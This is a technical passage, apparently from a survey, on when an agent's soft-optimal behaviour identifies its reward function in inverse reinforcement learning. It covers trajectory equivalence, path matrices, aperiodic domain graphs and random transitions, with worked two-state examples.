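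A standard repair is to make all trajectories equally long. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes doing this with an absorbing state, where the agent stays for ever after an episode ends and receives zero reward. Raising all rewards except the one in the absorbing state is then no longer a constant shift, so the old and new rewards count as different, as they should. If the analyst fixes the absorbing state's reward at zero for the whole family, no constant except zero can be added, and state-action equivalence becomes plain equality. Kostrikov and colleagues instead learn the absorbing state's reward from the demonstrations, so adding a constant to every reward, including that one, is harmless again.

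### Almost-strong identifiability and the chain of relations

Trajectory equivalence allows a different constant for each starting state. Shehab and colleagues add a stricter relation, strong trajectory equivalence, which requires one constant for all feasible trajectories:

$$r \sim_\omega \hat r \iff \hat r(\tau) - r(\tau) = c \quad\text{for every feasible trajectory } \tau .$$

They call a model almost-strongly identifiable if two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they are strong trajectory equivalent. With a single starting state, this is the same as weak identifiability. (In their formal definitions, "weak trajectory equivalence" is the relation that Kim and colleagues call trajectory equivalence. Their introduction, however, uses "trajectory equivalent" for rewards that produce the same trajectory distribution.)

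Writing ~d for distribution equivalence, which holds when two rewards produce the same behaviour, they obtain the chain

$$r \sim_{sa} \hat r \;\Rightarrow\; r \sim_\omega \hat r \;\Rightarrow\; r \sim_\tau \hat r \;\Rightarrow\; r \sim_d \hat r .$$

The first implication depends on the fixed horizon. The second holds because a constant that works for all trajectories also works for those from each start. The third is properness, which holds here because Shehab and colleagues assume the entropy objective throughout. A model is strongly, almost-strongly or weakly identifiable if distribution equivalence also implies the corresponding relation. Under this objective, strong identifiability therefore implies almost-strong identifiability, which implies weak identifiability.

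Shehab and colleagues also show that, for each relation, the rewards equivalent to r form a linear subspace shifted by r. The dimension of that subspace is the number of quantities that can vary freely within the equivalence class. Because the classes are nested, two of them are equal exactly when they have the same dimension.

The table gives these dimensions for four versions of the two-state problem. Each has two actions per state and no discounting. The agent is soft-optimal, and the reward can be any function of state and action.

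| Where the actions lead | Start | Decisions | State-action | Strong trajectory | Trajectory | Same behaviour | Strongest notion that holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one stays, one moves | L | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | strong |
| both to the other state | L or R | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | almost-strong |
| both to the other state | L or R | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | weak |
| both to L or R at random | L | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | none |

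When both actions lead to the other state and there are two decisions, the agent acts once in each state wherever it starts. Adding one constant to the rewards in L and another to the rewards in R therefore changes every total by the sum of the two constants.

With a third decision, an agent that starts in L acts twice in L and once in R, and an agent that starts in R does the reverse. Adding 1 to the reward in L and subtracting 1 from the reward in R therefore raises every total from L by 1 and lowers every total from R by 1. The agent's behaviour stays the same because it does not choose where it starts, but the totals do not all change by the same constant.

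In the last version, each action leads to L or R with equal probability. Extra reward for being in R changes the total reward of trajectories that pass through R, but gives the agent no reason to prefer either action. We can therefore learn less about the reward from the agent's behaviour than from its preferences over trajectories.

Kim and colleagues arrange MDP models in a Venn diagram of nested regions. The largest region contains the proper models. Within it are the weakly identifiable models, including soft-optimal agents with deterministic transitions and one known start. Within that region are the models that are both proper and strongly identifiable. A model with uniformly random transitions, as in the last row of the table, is proper but not weakly identifiable. A model is weakly but not strongly identifiable if its states fall into groups that the agent visits in a fixed rotation,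 like L and R when both actions lead to the other state.

The innermost region adds the condition that the agent can get from any state-action pair to any other. A weakly identifiable model that meets this condition is strongly identifiable at a long enough horizon exactly when it has no such fixed rotation. A single action that leaves the agent where it is guarantees that there is no such rotation. Strongly identifiable models that are not proper, such as the one with an assumed discount factor of 0, fall outside all four regions.

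### Weak identification in econometrics

Econometricians use "weak" and "strong" differently. Lewbel explains that weakly and strongly identified parameters are both point identified, meaning infinite data would determine their values, but their estimates behave differently in finite samples. A parameter is weakly identified when it is so close to being unidentified that the usual large-sample theory poorly describes the precision of its estimate.

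Weak identification typically comes from a weak instrument. An instrument is a variable that economists use to isolate the part of another variable's variation that is unrelated to the error in their equation. The parameter is not identified if the two variables are uncorrelated, and if their correlation is close to zero, small errors in estimating it cause large errors in the parameter estimate, even though the parameter is identified. For a common estimation method, Lewbel reports Staiger and Stock's rule of thumb that instruments are potentially weak if a test statistic for their relevance is below 10. Weak identification also depends on the amount of data, so the same parameter may be weakly identified with 100 observations and strongly identified with 1,000.

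A reward can be strongly identifiable in the sense of Kim and colleagues and still be weakly identified in the econometric sense. In the stay-or-move problem, staying in R earns 2 more than moving from R. By the usual large-sample formula, 1,000 observed runs estimate this difference with a standard error of about 0.14. If staying in L earned 5 instead of 1, the model would be the same and still strongly identifiable, but the agent would make a decision in R in only about one run in 2,600. The formula would then give a standard error of about 5 for 1,000 runs. Even that figure is misleading, because about two in three samples of that size would contain no decision in R and so provide no estimate of the difference.

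A result by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour connects the two meanings. It applies to rewards that are weighted sums of features and uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the distribution of the data responds to small changes in the weights. They prove that changing the weights in a given direction leaves behaviour the same exactly when the matrix gives zero information in that direction. Identifiability in the sense of Kim and colleagues depends on which directions have exactly zero information, and those are the same for all true weights. Econometric weakness arises when the information is close to zero relative to the sample size, and the amount of information depends on the true weights. In the example, raising one reward from 1 to 5 cut the information about R's rewards by a factor of about 1,200.

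More data can overcome this weakness. With a million runs, the standard error of the estimated difference in R would be about 0.16. To study weak identification with large-sample theory, econometricians therefore have to assume that the true correlation shrinks as the sample grows. A reward that is weakly but not strongly identifiable in the sense of Kim and colleagues needs no such assumption, because its ambiguity remains however large the sample. If both actions lead to the other state, for example, we learn no more from a million runs than from ten about how the rewards in L compare with those in R.

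## When does behaviour reveal preferences over whole trajectories?

Entropy-regularised models are proper, so trajectory-equivalent rewards always produce the same behaviour. They are weakly identifiable if rewards that produce the same behaviour are also always trajectory-equivalent. Whether this holds depends on how much control the agent has over where its actions lead.

### Deterministic transitions

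Kim and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that an entropy-regularised model is weakly identifiable if its transitions are deterministic and the agent always starts in the same state. The theorem holds for every horizon and every family of rewards.

Their proof uses the exponential formula from the two-state example, which holds for any number of decisions as long as the entropy is undiscounted. With a general entropy weight λ, it becomes

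$$p_r(\tau) = \frac{e^{r(\tau)/\lambda}}{Z_r},$$

where Z_r is the sum of the numerators over all feasible trajectories. Suppose that r and r̂ produce the same behaviour. Setting the two distributions equal and taking logarithms gives

$$\hat r(\tau) - r(\tau) = \lambda\,(\log Z_{\hat r} - \log Z_r)\quad\text{for every feasible } \tau .$$

The right side does not depend on the trajectory, so the two rewards are trajectory equivalent.

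The formula also lets an observer who knows λ measure preferences directly. In the two-state example, where λ is 1, the agent stays in L twice about 2.7 times as often as it stays once and then moves. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, which is how much more reward the agent gets by staying twice.

### Discounted entropy

Shehab et al. and Cao et al. assume that the agent also discounts its entropy bonus. Under that assumption, the exponential formula fails. The theorem still holds, but it needs a different proof.

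Number the decisions from 0 to N − 1, and let V_t(s) be the value of being in state s at decision t, with V_N = 0. If action a leads from s to s′ with certainty, the softmax rule gives

$$\lambda \log \pi_t(a\mid s) = r(s,a) + \gamma V_{t+1}(s') - V_t(s).$$

Multiply this equation by γᵗ and add it up along a trajectory. The value of each intermediate state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel and only the starting value remains:

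$$\lambda \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \log \pi_t(a_t\mid s_t) = r(\tau) - V_0(s_0).$$

The left side depends only on behaviour, so if r and r̂ produce the same behaviour, r(τ) − V₀(s₀) equals r̂(τ) − V̂₀(s₀), where V̂ is the value under r̂. The trajectory totals r̂(τ) and r(τ) therefore differ by V̂₀(s₀) − V₀(s₀), which is the same for all trajectories from s₀.

The table applies this to the two-state example with λ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.5 on both reward and entropy. The starting value is 2.10.

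| First decision | Second decision | Discounted reward | Probability | Discounted sum of log probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay in L | stay in L | 1.5 | 0.47 | −0.60 |
| stay in L | move from L | 1 | 0.17 | −1.10 |
| move from L | stay in R | 1 | 0.31 | −1.10 |
| move from L | move from R | 0 | 0.04 | −2.10 |

In every row, the last column equals the discounted reward minus 2.10. The two middle trajectories have the same reward but very different probabilities, which is impossible under the exponential formula. An observer who relied on that formula would wrongly conclude that moving and then staying earns 0.59 more than staying and then moving.

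This proof also shows that weak identifiability does not require a single starting state. If there are several starting states, the constant V̂₀(s₀) − V₀(s₀) can differ between them, which trajectory equivalence permits.

### What randomness adds

When transitions are random, the agent chooses an action before it knows the next state. The softmax rule then contains the average of V_{t+1} over the possible next states, while the next term in the sum contains V_{t+1} at the state that the agent actually reached. The two no longer cancel, and the sum becomes

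$$r(\tau) - V_0(s_0) = \lambda \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \log \pi_t(a_t\mid s_t) + \sum_{t=0}^{N-2} \gamma^{t+1}\Big(V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb E\big[V_{t+1}(s')\mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big).$$

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive the undiscounted version. Each term in the last sum measures how much better the next state turned out to be than the average for that action. These terms average zero, but they can be large on a particular trajectory. The observer cannot calculate them from behaviour because they depend on values, which depend on the unknown reward.

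Now let r and r̂ produce the same behaviour, and write D_t(s) for V̂_t(s) − V_t(s), the difference between the values of a state under the two rewards. Subtracting the equation for r from the one for r̂ removes the action probabilities:

$$\hat r(\tau) - r(\tau) = D_0(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{N-2} \gamma^{t+1}\Big(D_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb E\big[D_{t+1}(s')\mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big).$$

The rewards are trajectory equivalent if the last sum is the same for every trajectory from s₀. Its terms have mean zero and are uncorrelated with each other, so for a positive discount factor the sum can be the same for every trajectory only if every term is zero. Two rewards that produce the same behaviour are therefore trajectory equivalent exactly when, for every action the agent might take before its last decision, D is the same at all the states that action could lead to. This always holds when transitions are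 deterministic, because each action leads to only one state.

If the reward can change freely from one decision to the next, this condition determines whether weak identifiability holds. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's characterisation of the reward changes that preserve behaviour implies that D can be any function of time and state in this case, so one accessible action with an uncertain result before the last decision is enough to prevent weak identifiability. A reward that stays fixed over time restricts D, so some environments with random outcomes might still be weakly identifiable.

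### A state worth 10 more

Kim and colleagues give an example in which weak identifiability fails. Whatever the agent does, its next state is equally likely to be any of the states. Every action earns c, except in one special state, where every action earns c + 10. The agent cannot make visiting that state more likely, so all policies have the same expected reward, and the agent maximises its entropy by choosing actions uniformly at random. It would behave the same way if every action earned c in every state. The two rewards are not trajectory equivalent, however, because only the first gives a higher total to trajectories that visit the special state.

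In a two-state version, the agent starts in L, makes two undiscounted decisions, and goes to L or R with equal probability after the first. Each action earns 10 in R and 0 in L. At the second decision, R has a value of 10.69 and L a value of 0.69, so the luck term is +5 for reaching R and −5 for returning to L. The luck term accounts for the whole difference of 10 between the trajectory totals, because every action has probability one half.

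More generally, an observer of an environment like this can learn how the actions within a state compare but not how the states compare. If all n states are accessible, we could add a different constant to the rewards in each state without changing behaviour. Adding the same constant in every state doesn't affect how trajectories compare, but the other n − 1 degrees of freedom can.

### The mistaken trajectory formula

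The example also refutes a formula that, according to Kim and colleagues, many researchers wrongly believe to describe soft-optimal behaviour in random environments:

$$p_r(\tau) \propto e^{r(\tau)}\,\mu_0(s_0)\prod_{t=1}^{N-1} P(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1}).$$

The formula multiplies the exponential of the trajectory reward by the probabilities of the starting state and the transitions. If it were correct, every environment with random transitions would be weakly identifiable. The observer knows the transition probabilities, so they could divide them out and apply the proof of Theorem 1 to what remained.

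In the two-state version, the environment sends the agent to each state half the time, so trajectories through R are as common as those that return to L. The formula makes them about 22,000 times as likely. No policy could produce the formula's distribution, because the agent would need to influence the outcome of the transition as well as choose the action.

The true distribution multiplies the same transition probabilities by the agent's action probabilities instead of the exponential of the reward. Cao and colleagues compare the two expressions and conclude that methods based on the mistaken formula implicitly assume a myopic demonstrator, one who chooses actions by their immediate reward alone.

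They then work out what such a method would learn from a soft-optimal agent who does look ahead, using a variant of guided cost learning (a 2016 algorithm) that lets the reward change over time. The variant's model can match the agent's trajectory distribution perfectly, but the reward that does so is the true reward plus the expected value of the next state minus the value of the current one, up to a constant for each time step. The method therefore counts good prospects as immediate reward. The learned reward equals the true reward, up to those constants, only if all states have the same value at any given time.

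In the two-state version, the best fit is a constant reward, so the method would miss the 10. That doesn't harm imitation in the same environment. But if the agent later became able to choose its next state, it would start going to R, and the learned reward would not predict this.

### Random environments that are weakly identifiable

Kim and colleagues left open when, "if ever", random environments are weakly identifiable. Later results on strong identifiability show that some are. Cao and colleagues prove that a reward fixed over time can be determined up to a constant in some random environments, provided the agent's actions affect next-state probabilities in enough independent ways. Shehab and colleagues found the same in their open grid, where the agent sometimes slips. These models are proper under the entropy objective, so by Proposition 1 they are weakly identifiable too.

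A slippery version of the stay-or-move problem shows why. Each action now has its intended result with probability 0.9 and the opposite result with probability 0.1. The agent starts in L and makes two decisions. Let h = r̂ − r be the difference between two rewards that produce the same behaviour. Applying the softmax rule to both rewards and subtracting gives

$$h(s,a) = D_t(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb E\big[D_{t+1}(s')\mid s,a\big].$$

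At the second decision there is no future, so h(s,a) equals D₁(s) for both actions. Staying and moving in L therefore have the same h. At the first decision, this is possible only if the expected value of D₁ is also the same for both actions:

$$0.9\,D_1(L) + 0.1\,D_1(R) = 0.1\,D_1(L) + 0.9\,D_1(R).$$

This forces D₁(L) and D₁(R) to be equal, so h is one constant everywhere. If both actions led to L and R with equal probability, the two sides of the equation would be identical, so it would impose no restriction.

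The agent's influence on the next state can therefore be very small without destroying identifiability, but the difference in value between L and R then becomes hard to estimate accurately. To compare the two states, the observer measures how the agent's preference for staying in L changes between the two decisions. Without discounting, this change equals the difference in value multiplied by how much the action changes the probability of being in L next. When the intended result has probability 0.9, the multiplier is 0.8. If that probability were 0.51, the multiplier would be 0.02, and any error in the estimated preferences would produce an error 50 times as large in the estimated difference in value.

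Random environments can also be weakly identifiable without being strongly identifiable. Suppose that both actions in L lead at random to R₁ or R₂, with probabilities that differ between the two actions, and that every action in R₁ or R₂ leads back to L. The agent makes three decisions, first in L, then in R₁ or R₂, and then in L again. The last decision shows that both actions in L have the same h. As in the slippery problem, the first decision then forces D₁ to be the same in R₁ and R₂, so the behaviour reveals how trajectories compare. But every trajectory contains two actions in L and one in R₁ or R₂, so the observer cannot tell how much of the total reward comes from L and how much from R₁ or R₂.

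### Testing a given environment

Kim and colleagues' test for strong identifiability assumes that the model is weakly identifiable, but they show how to establish this only for deterministic transitions. Shehab and colleagues give a condition that also covers random transitions. It applies when the reward can be any function of state and action.

The first step is to find every change to the reward that leaves the policy unchanged. These changes are the functions h that satisfy the equation for h(s,a) above for every action at every accessible pair of step and state. The unknowns are the entries of h and the values D_t(s). Since the equations are linear, the solutions for h form a linear subspace, K.

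They then describe the changes that add the same amount to every trajectory from a given start. For each starting state s₀, they build a matrix M(s₀) with one row for each feasible trajectory and one column for each state-action pair. Each entry is the discounted number of times that the trajectory visits the pair, so multiplying the matrix by h gives the amount that h adds to each trajectory. The kernel of the matrix contains the changes that add nothing to any trajectory. Adding a constant to every reward also affects all trajectories equally. The model is therefore weakly identifiable if and only if

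$$K \subseteq \bigcap_{s_0}\big(\mathrm{span}(\mathbf 1) + \ker M(s_0)\big),$$

where **1** is the reward that equals 1 everywhere. For almost-strong identifiability, Shehab and colleagues stack the matrices for all starting states into a single matrix M and require K to lie in span(**1**) + ker M.

In the two-state problem with equally likely next states, K is two-dimensional. One basis vector adds 1 to both rewards in L, and the other adds 1 to both rewards in R. The second adds 1 to trajectories that visit R and nothing to the rest, so the condition fails. In the slippery version, K contains only constants, so the condition holds.

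The difficulty is the number of rows, which typically grows exponentially with the horizon. The open 25-cell grid has four actions and up to five possible next cells at each step, so a horizon of 15 gives roughly 10¹⁸ trajectories, and no computer could store a matrix with that many rows.

Shehab and colleagues avoid storing it by checking trajectories one at a time. They compute a basis of K, treat each basis vector as a change to the reward, and calculate how much it adds to each trajectory. The model is almost-strongly identifiable if each basis vector adds the same amount to every trajectory, though the amount can differ between basis vectors. To test for weak identifiability, they run the same check separately for each starting state. This saves memory but can still be slow. Finding two trajectories with different totals for the same basis vector is enough to show that the condition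 fails, but confirming that it holds requires checking every trajectory.

An analyst can avoid listing trajectories by working backwards from the last decision, as in the commuter example. For each basis vector, the analyst computes the largest and smallest amounts it can add to a trajectory from a given start, allowing any action and any possible next state at each step. All trajectories from that start gain the same amount exactly when the two are equal, and the work grows only in proportion to the horizon. For almost-strong identifiability, the analyst compares the largest and smallest amounts across all starting states together.

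## When does behaviour reveal the reward of each state and action?

In a weakly identifiable model, behaviour shows how much more the agent values one trajectory than another. To learn the reward of each state and action, an observer must also divide each trajectory's total reward among its steps. This requires comparing enough different trajectories, and the domain and the horizon determine whether enough exist.

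### What the last decision leaves open

The last decision is the easiest to interpret, because it can affect no later reward except a terminal reward g, which we assume the observer knows. Let v(s) be the value of being in state s at the last decision. Cao and colleagues rearrange the softmax rule to get

$$r(s,a) = v(s) + \lambda \log \pi_{N-1}(a\mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\, g(s').$$

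The observer knows everything on the right except v(s). The last decision therefore gives the differences between the rewards of the actions in each state the agent can occupy at that point. One number per state remains unknown, and the observer has to infer it from the earlier decisions.

In the original two-state example, with λ = 1, no discounting and no terminal reward, the agent stays at the second decision with probability 0.73 in L and 0.88 in R. Taking logarithms gives

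$$r(L,\text{stay}) = v(L) - 0.31, \qquad r(L,\text{move}) = v(L) - 1.31,$$
$$r(R,\text{stay}) = v(R) - 0.13, \qquad r(R,\text{move}) = v(R) - 2.13.$$

At the first decision the agent stays in L with probability 0.546, so the log odds of staying are 0.19. This must equal the difference between the two Q values, 1 + v(L) − v(R), so v(R) exceeds v(L) by 0.81. Substituting this into the four equations gives rewards of 1, 0, 2 and 0, each plus the same constant.

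The calculation fails if the observer does not know the terminal reward, because potential shaping then leaves behaviour unchanged as long as the terminal reward changes to match. In the two-state example, an observer could subtract 1 from the reward for moving out of L, add 1 to the reward for moving out of R, and add 1 for finishing in R without changing any trajectory's total reward. Kang notes that over an infinite horizon this ambiguity remains however rich the data.

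### The path matrix

Kim and colleagues prove that a weakly identifiable model is strongly identifiable if and only if trajectory-equivalent rewards are always state-action equivalent. For such a model, strong identifiability therefore depends only on the domain and the horizon, which determine whether the total rewards of all feasible trajectories are enough to recover the individual rewards that make them up.

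Kim and colleagues' path matrix A has one row for each feasible trajectory and one column for each state-action pair. Each entry is the number of times the trajectory visits the pair. Without discounting, multiplying A by the vector of rewards gives the total reward of each trajectory. With discounting, a visit at step t counts as γᵗ, which gives the matrix M from the test for weak identifiability. Kim and colleagues compare the problem with network tomography, in which engineers infer quantities for single links from measurements along whole paths.

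Suppose the model is weakly identifiable, there is one starting state and no discounting, and the reward can be any function of state and action. The model is then strongly identifiable if and only if the rank of A equals the number of state-action pairs. To see why full column rank is sufficient, let h be the difference between two trajectory-equivalent rewards. Then h adds the same amount k to every trajectory's total reward, so every entry of Ah is k. Each row of A sums to the horizon N, so setting every entry of h to k/N is one solution. If A has full column rank, this is the only solution.

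For the two-state example, order the columns as staying in L, moving from L, staying in R and moving from R. The four trajectories give

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&1&1&0\\0&1&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant of A is 2, so A has full rank. The logarithms of the four trajectory probabilities are −0.92, −1.92, −0.92 and −2.92, which are the trajectory totals minus log Z. Solving the system from the top row down gives −0.46 for staying in L, −1.46 for moving from L, 0.54 for staying in R and −1.46 for moving from R. These are the true rewards of 1, 0, 2 and 0, each minus 1.46, which is half of log Z.

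Now remove the option to stay, so that both actions lead to the other state. The path matrix for two decisions becomes

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1&0\\1&0&0&1\\0&1&1&0\\0&1&0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

where the first two columns are the actions in L and the last two are the actions in R. Its rank is only 3, because the first two columns and the last two have the same sum.

With a discount factor γ, the corresponding ambiguity comes from adding c to both rewards in L and subtracting c/γ from both rewards in R. If γ is 0.5 and c is 1, an agent in L gains 1 now and loses 0.5 × 2 = 1 at the next step. A longer horizon does not remove the ambiguity, since the changes keep cancelling in pairs. If the number of decisions N is odd, a gain of γᴺ⁻¹c is left over, but it is the same for every trajectory from L.

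### Domain graphs, coverability and aperiodicity

The path matrix can have a very large number of rows, so Kim and colleagues look for properties of the domain that guarantee full rank. They draw a domain graph with one vertex for each state-action pair. An edge runs from (s, a) to (s′, a′) if taking a in s can lead to s′. A trajectory with N decisions is a path with N vertices and N − 1 edges.

The graph is strongly connected if there is a path from every vertex to every other. Kim and colleagues give physics simulators, household navigation, mazes and some investment problems as examples.

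A vertex covers the graph in k steps if the agent can get from it to every vertex in exactly k steps. The graph is coverable if some starting vertex covers it for some k. In the two-state example, an agent that begins by staying in L can only be in L one step later, but after two steps it can be at any of the four vertices, so this starting vertex covers the graph in two steps. If both actions lead to the other state, the agent alternates between L and R. It can reach every vertex, but not all in the same number of steps, so the graph is not coverable.

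A graph is aperiodic if no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle. Staying in L twice in a row follows an edge from a vertex to itself, which is a cycle of length 1, so the original graph is aperiodic. When both actions lead to the other state, every cycle has an even length, so the graph is not aperiodic.

### The strong identification theorem

Kim and colleagues' Theorem 2 applies to proper models with strongly connected domain graphs. It has two parts:

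- If the model is weakly identifiable, a starting vertex covers the graph in k steps, and the horizon is at least 2k + 1 decisions, then the model is strongly identifiable.
- If the model is strongly identifiable, then it is weakly identifiable and its graph is coverable.

The second part needs a reward family that contains all functions of state and action. A family with only one reward is identifiable in any domain.

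Here is why 2k + 1 decisions are enough. Let h again be the difference between two trajectory-equivalent rewards, and let u be the starting vertex that covers the graph in k steps. The agent can also reach any vertex from u in any larger number of steps, because every vertex has at least one predecessor. With 2k + 1 decisions or more, it can therefore start at u and return there with exactly k steps remaining, or with exactly k − 1.

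Consider all the ways to continue from u for k steps. They follow the same opening, and all complete trajectories gain the same total from h, so all these continuations must gain the same amount, C_k. In the same way, all continuations for k − 1 steps gain one amount, C_{k−1}. A continuation for k steps that ends at vertex w consists of a continuation for k − 1 steps plus a visit to w, so

$$C_k = C_{k-1} + \gamma^k h(w).$$

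The agent can end at any vertex, so h must have the same value everywhere. The two rewards therefore differ by a constant.

Kim and colleagues prove that a strongly connected graph is coverable exactly when it is aperiodic, which is easier to recognise in a large graph. A three-state example from Cao and colleagues shows why. From A the agent can go to B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B. Two cycles pass through A, one of length 2 (A, B, A) and one of length 3 (A, C, B, A). Every whole number from 2 upwards is a sum of 2s and 3s, so the agent can return to A after any number of steps except 1. To be in a chosen state at a chosen later time, it goes round these cycles until the right number of steps remains and then takes the shortest route.

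The same method works for any two cycles through a vertex whose lengths are coprime (have no common divisor greater than 1). If the lengths are R and R′, every whole number from RR′ upwards is a sum of Rs and R′s. An aperiodic graph may not have two such cycles, but the agent can combine shorter ones to get them. For example, no two of the lengths 6, 10 and 15 are coprime, but if cycles of these lengths share a vertex, going round the first two in turn takes 16 steps, which is coprime to 15.

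Conversely, every coverable graph is aperiodic. If a vertex covers the graph in k steps, it also does so in k + 1. The agent can therefore return to that vertex in k steps or in k + 1, and no integer greater than 1 divides both numbers.

This gives Corollary 2. If a model is proper and weakly identifiable and its graph is strongly connected, then it is strongly identifiable at every sufficiently long horizon exactly when the graph is aperiodic.

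The guaranteed horizon is often longer than necessary. For deterministic transitions, Cao and colleagues derive shorter guaranteed horizons. Suppose the agent can reach every state from the start within d steps. If it can also stay in the starting state, d + 1 decisions are enough. If instead two cycles with coprime lengths R and R′ pass through the starting state, d + RR′ decisions are enough. The table compares these guarantees with the shortest horizon that works without discounting.

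| Domain | Theorem 2 | Cao and colleagues | Shortest horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| L and R, with staying allowed | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| A, B and C, starting in A | 11 | 7 | 5 |

In the three-state domain, four decisions are too few to identify the rewards. Every trajectory visits A twice and makes two visits to B or C, so adding 1 to the rewards in A and subtracting 1 from those in B and C leaves every trajectory's total reward unchanged. With five decisions, the agent's visit counts for (A, B, C) can be (3, 2, 0), (2, 2, 1) or (2, 1, 2). These three sets of counts are linearly independent, so the corresponding total rewards determine the reward of each state.

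Suppose a neuroscientist wants to infer what a mouse values from its movements in a maze with cheese, scents and traps. Kim and colleagues recommend giving the mouse the option to remain still, because this adds an edge from a vertex to itself, and one such edge makes a strongly connected graph aperiodic. The advice assumes that the mouse is soft-optimal, that its actions have deterministic outcomes, and that each run is long enough.

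### Two tests on the graph

For strongly connected graphs, Kim and colleagues test for aperiodicity by building the domain graph and computing its period, which is the greatest common divisor of all cycle lengths. The test returns "yes" if the period is 1. They compute the period with an algorithm that Eric Denardo published in 1977 in *Periods of Connected Networks and Powers of Nonnegative Matrices*.

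One version of the algorithm, in *An optimal algorithm for the period of a strongly connected digraph* (1993), avoids listing the cycles by modifying breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from one vertex. It labels each vertex with the smallest number of steps needed to reach it from that starting vertex. For each edge, it adds 1 to the label of the vertex where the edge begins and subtracts the label of the vertex where it ends. The period is the greatest common divisor of the results.

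In the original two-state example, the edge from staying in L to itself gives 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the period is 1. If both actions lead to the other state, a search that starts at one of the actions in L gives the two actions in R the label 1 and the other action in L the label 2. Every edge then gives either 0 or 2, so the period is 2. The time and memory needed grow in proportion to the number of edges.

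The second test also works on graphs that are not strongly connected, and it checks coverability:

1. Build a matrix with one row and one column for each state-action pair. The entry for (s, a) and (s′, a′) is the probability that taking a in s leads to s′.
2. Raise the matrix to the power n², where n is the number of pairs. An entry in the result is positive if the agent can get from one pair to the other in exactly n² steps.
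3. Look at the rows for the starting pairs, and return "yes" if they contain no zeros.

The definition of coverability requires only one row without zeros, although the printed algorithm refers to the rows for all starting pairs.

Checking the power n² is enough. Denardo proved that, in a strongly connected, aperiodic graph, a vertex on a cycle of length m covers the graph in every number of steps from (n − 1)m upwards. Every vertex lies on a cycle of length n or less, so n² steps are always enough. Kim and colleagues prove the same bound for graphs that are not strongly connected.

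Repeated squaring keeps the calculation manageable. With 100 pairs, the required power is 10,000, which takes about 14 squarings. The running time is of order n³ log n and the memory is of order n², so this test needs more computing resources than the first.

Passing the second test is sufficient for strong identifiability at long horizons, given weak identifiability, but it is not necessary. Suppose an agent starts in X or Y with equal probability. From either state, it can stay or move to Z, where it remains whatever it does. No starting pair covers the graph, because an agent that starts in X never reaches Y, and vice versa. Even so, the agent's behaviour over two decisions determines every reward up to one constant. Runs that start in X show how the rewards in X differ from those in Z, and runs that start in Y do the same for Y and Z. Kim and colleagues leave open which conditions are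 both necessary and sufficient for graphs of this kind.

Neither test depends on the actual horizon, so a "yes" means only that some horizon is long enough. The two-state example passes even if the agent makes only one decision, in which case its behaviour reveals nothing about R. The tests also assume that the model is weakly identifiable. If every action leads to every state with equal probability, each vertex has an edge to every vertex, including itself. Both tests then return "yes", but the model is not identifiable at any horizon.

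### Full access and full action rank

Cao and colleagues give conditions that cover random transitions and do not assume weak identifiability. They consider a single starting state and a reward that stays fixed over time.

A domain has full access at horizon N if the agent can be in any state at the last of N decisions. Cao and colleagues prove that strong identifiability is impossible unless the domain has full access at that horizon or a longer one. There are three ways to fail:

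- The agent can never reach some state, so its behaviour contains no information about the rewards there.
- The agent can never return to its starting state. Adding a constant to the rewards in that state then changes no decision, because the agent collects the constant once whatever it does.
- The agent can return to its starting state only at multiples of some number greater than 1. The rewards then have the same kind of ambiguity as when both actions lead to the other state.

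The example with X, Y and Z escapes this result only because it has two starting states.

Full access alone is not enough when transitions are random, because the agent also needs some influence over where it goes. For each plan of actions, compute the expected discounted number of visits to every state:

$$d(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid s_0, \text{plan}).$$

The domain has full action rank at horizon N if the vectors d for all plans span as many dimensions as there are states. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if the domain has both full access and full action rank (Cao and colleagues, Theorem 4). If it has full access but not full action rank, the reward is not identifiable.

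The proof starts from what the last decision leaves open, the numbers v(s). Working backwards from there, each plan gives one linear equation,

$$V_0(s_0) = \sum_s d(s)\,v(s) + G,$$

where G depends only on the plan and on things that the observer knows. The left side is the same for every plan, because the softmax rule gives the same state value whichever action we use to calculate it. With as many linearly independent plans as states, the equations determine all the v(s) once we fix V₀(s₀). Changing V₀(s₀) shifts every v(s) by the same amount, which adds a constant to the reward.

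In the two-state example with random outcomes, suppose each action has its intended result with probability 0.9. Over two undiscounted decisions, an agent that plans to stay in L at the first decision expects 1.9 visits to L and 0.1 to R, while one that plans to move expects 1.1 and 0.9. These two vectors of expected visits are linearly independent, so the domain has full action rank. If both actions lead to L or R with equal probability, either plan gives 1.5 expected visits to L and 0.5 to R, and the rank is 1.

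A plan should be able to prescribe different actions in different states. Cao and colleagues write plans as fixed sequences of actions, but a footnote allows an "action" to be a rule that assigns an action to each state. This matters for the negative half of the theorem because an action might make an outcome more likely in one state and less likely in another. The two effects can cancel in every fixed sequence, even though the agent's behaviour in each state reveals them.

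Cao and colleagues also give a simpler sufficient condition, which is that every state has as many actions with linearly independent next-state probabilities as it has possible next states. Weighted combinations of the actions, with negative weights allowed, can then reproduce a transition to any one of those next states with probability 1. The plans therefore span the same space as in a deterministic domain with the same possible transitions, and the earlier horizon guarantees still apply.

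The rewards can be hard to estimate even with full action rank. In the two-state example, errors grew 50-fold when each action had its intended result with probability 0.51. With that probability, the expected visits to the two states would be 1.51 and 0.49 for staying and 1.49 and 0.51 for moving, so the two pairs are barely linearly independent.

### The kernel test

Checking full action rank by listing plans takes a lot of computation. With four actions and a horizon of 15, there are 4¹⁴, or about 268 million, fixed action sequences before the last decision, and many more plans that depend on the state. Shehab and colleagues give a test that avoids this listing and runs in time polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and decisions. It applies when the reward can be any function of state and action.

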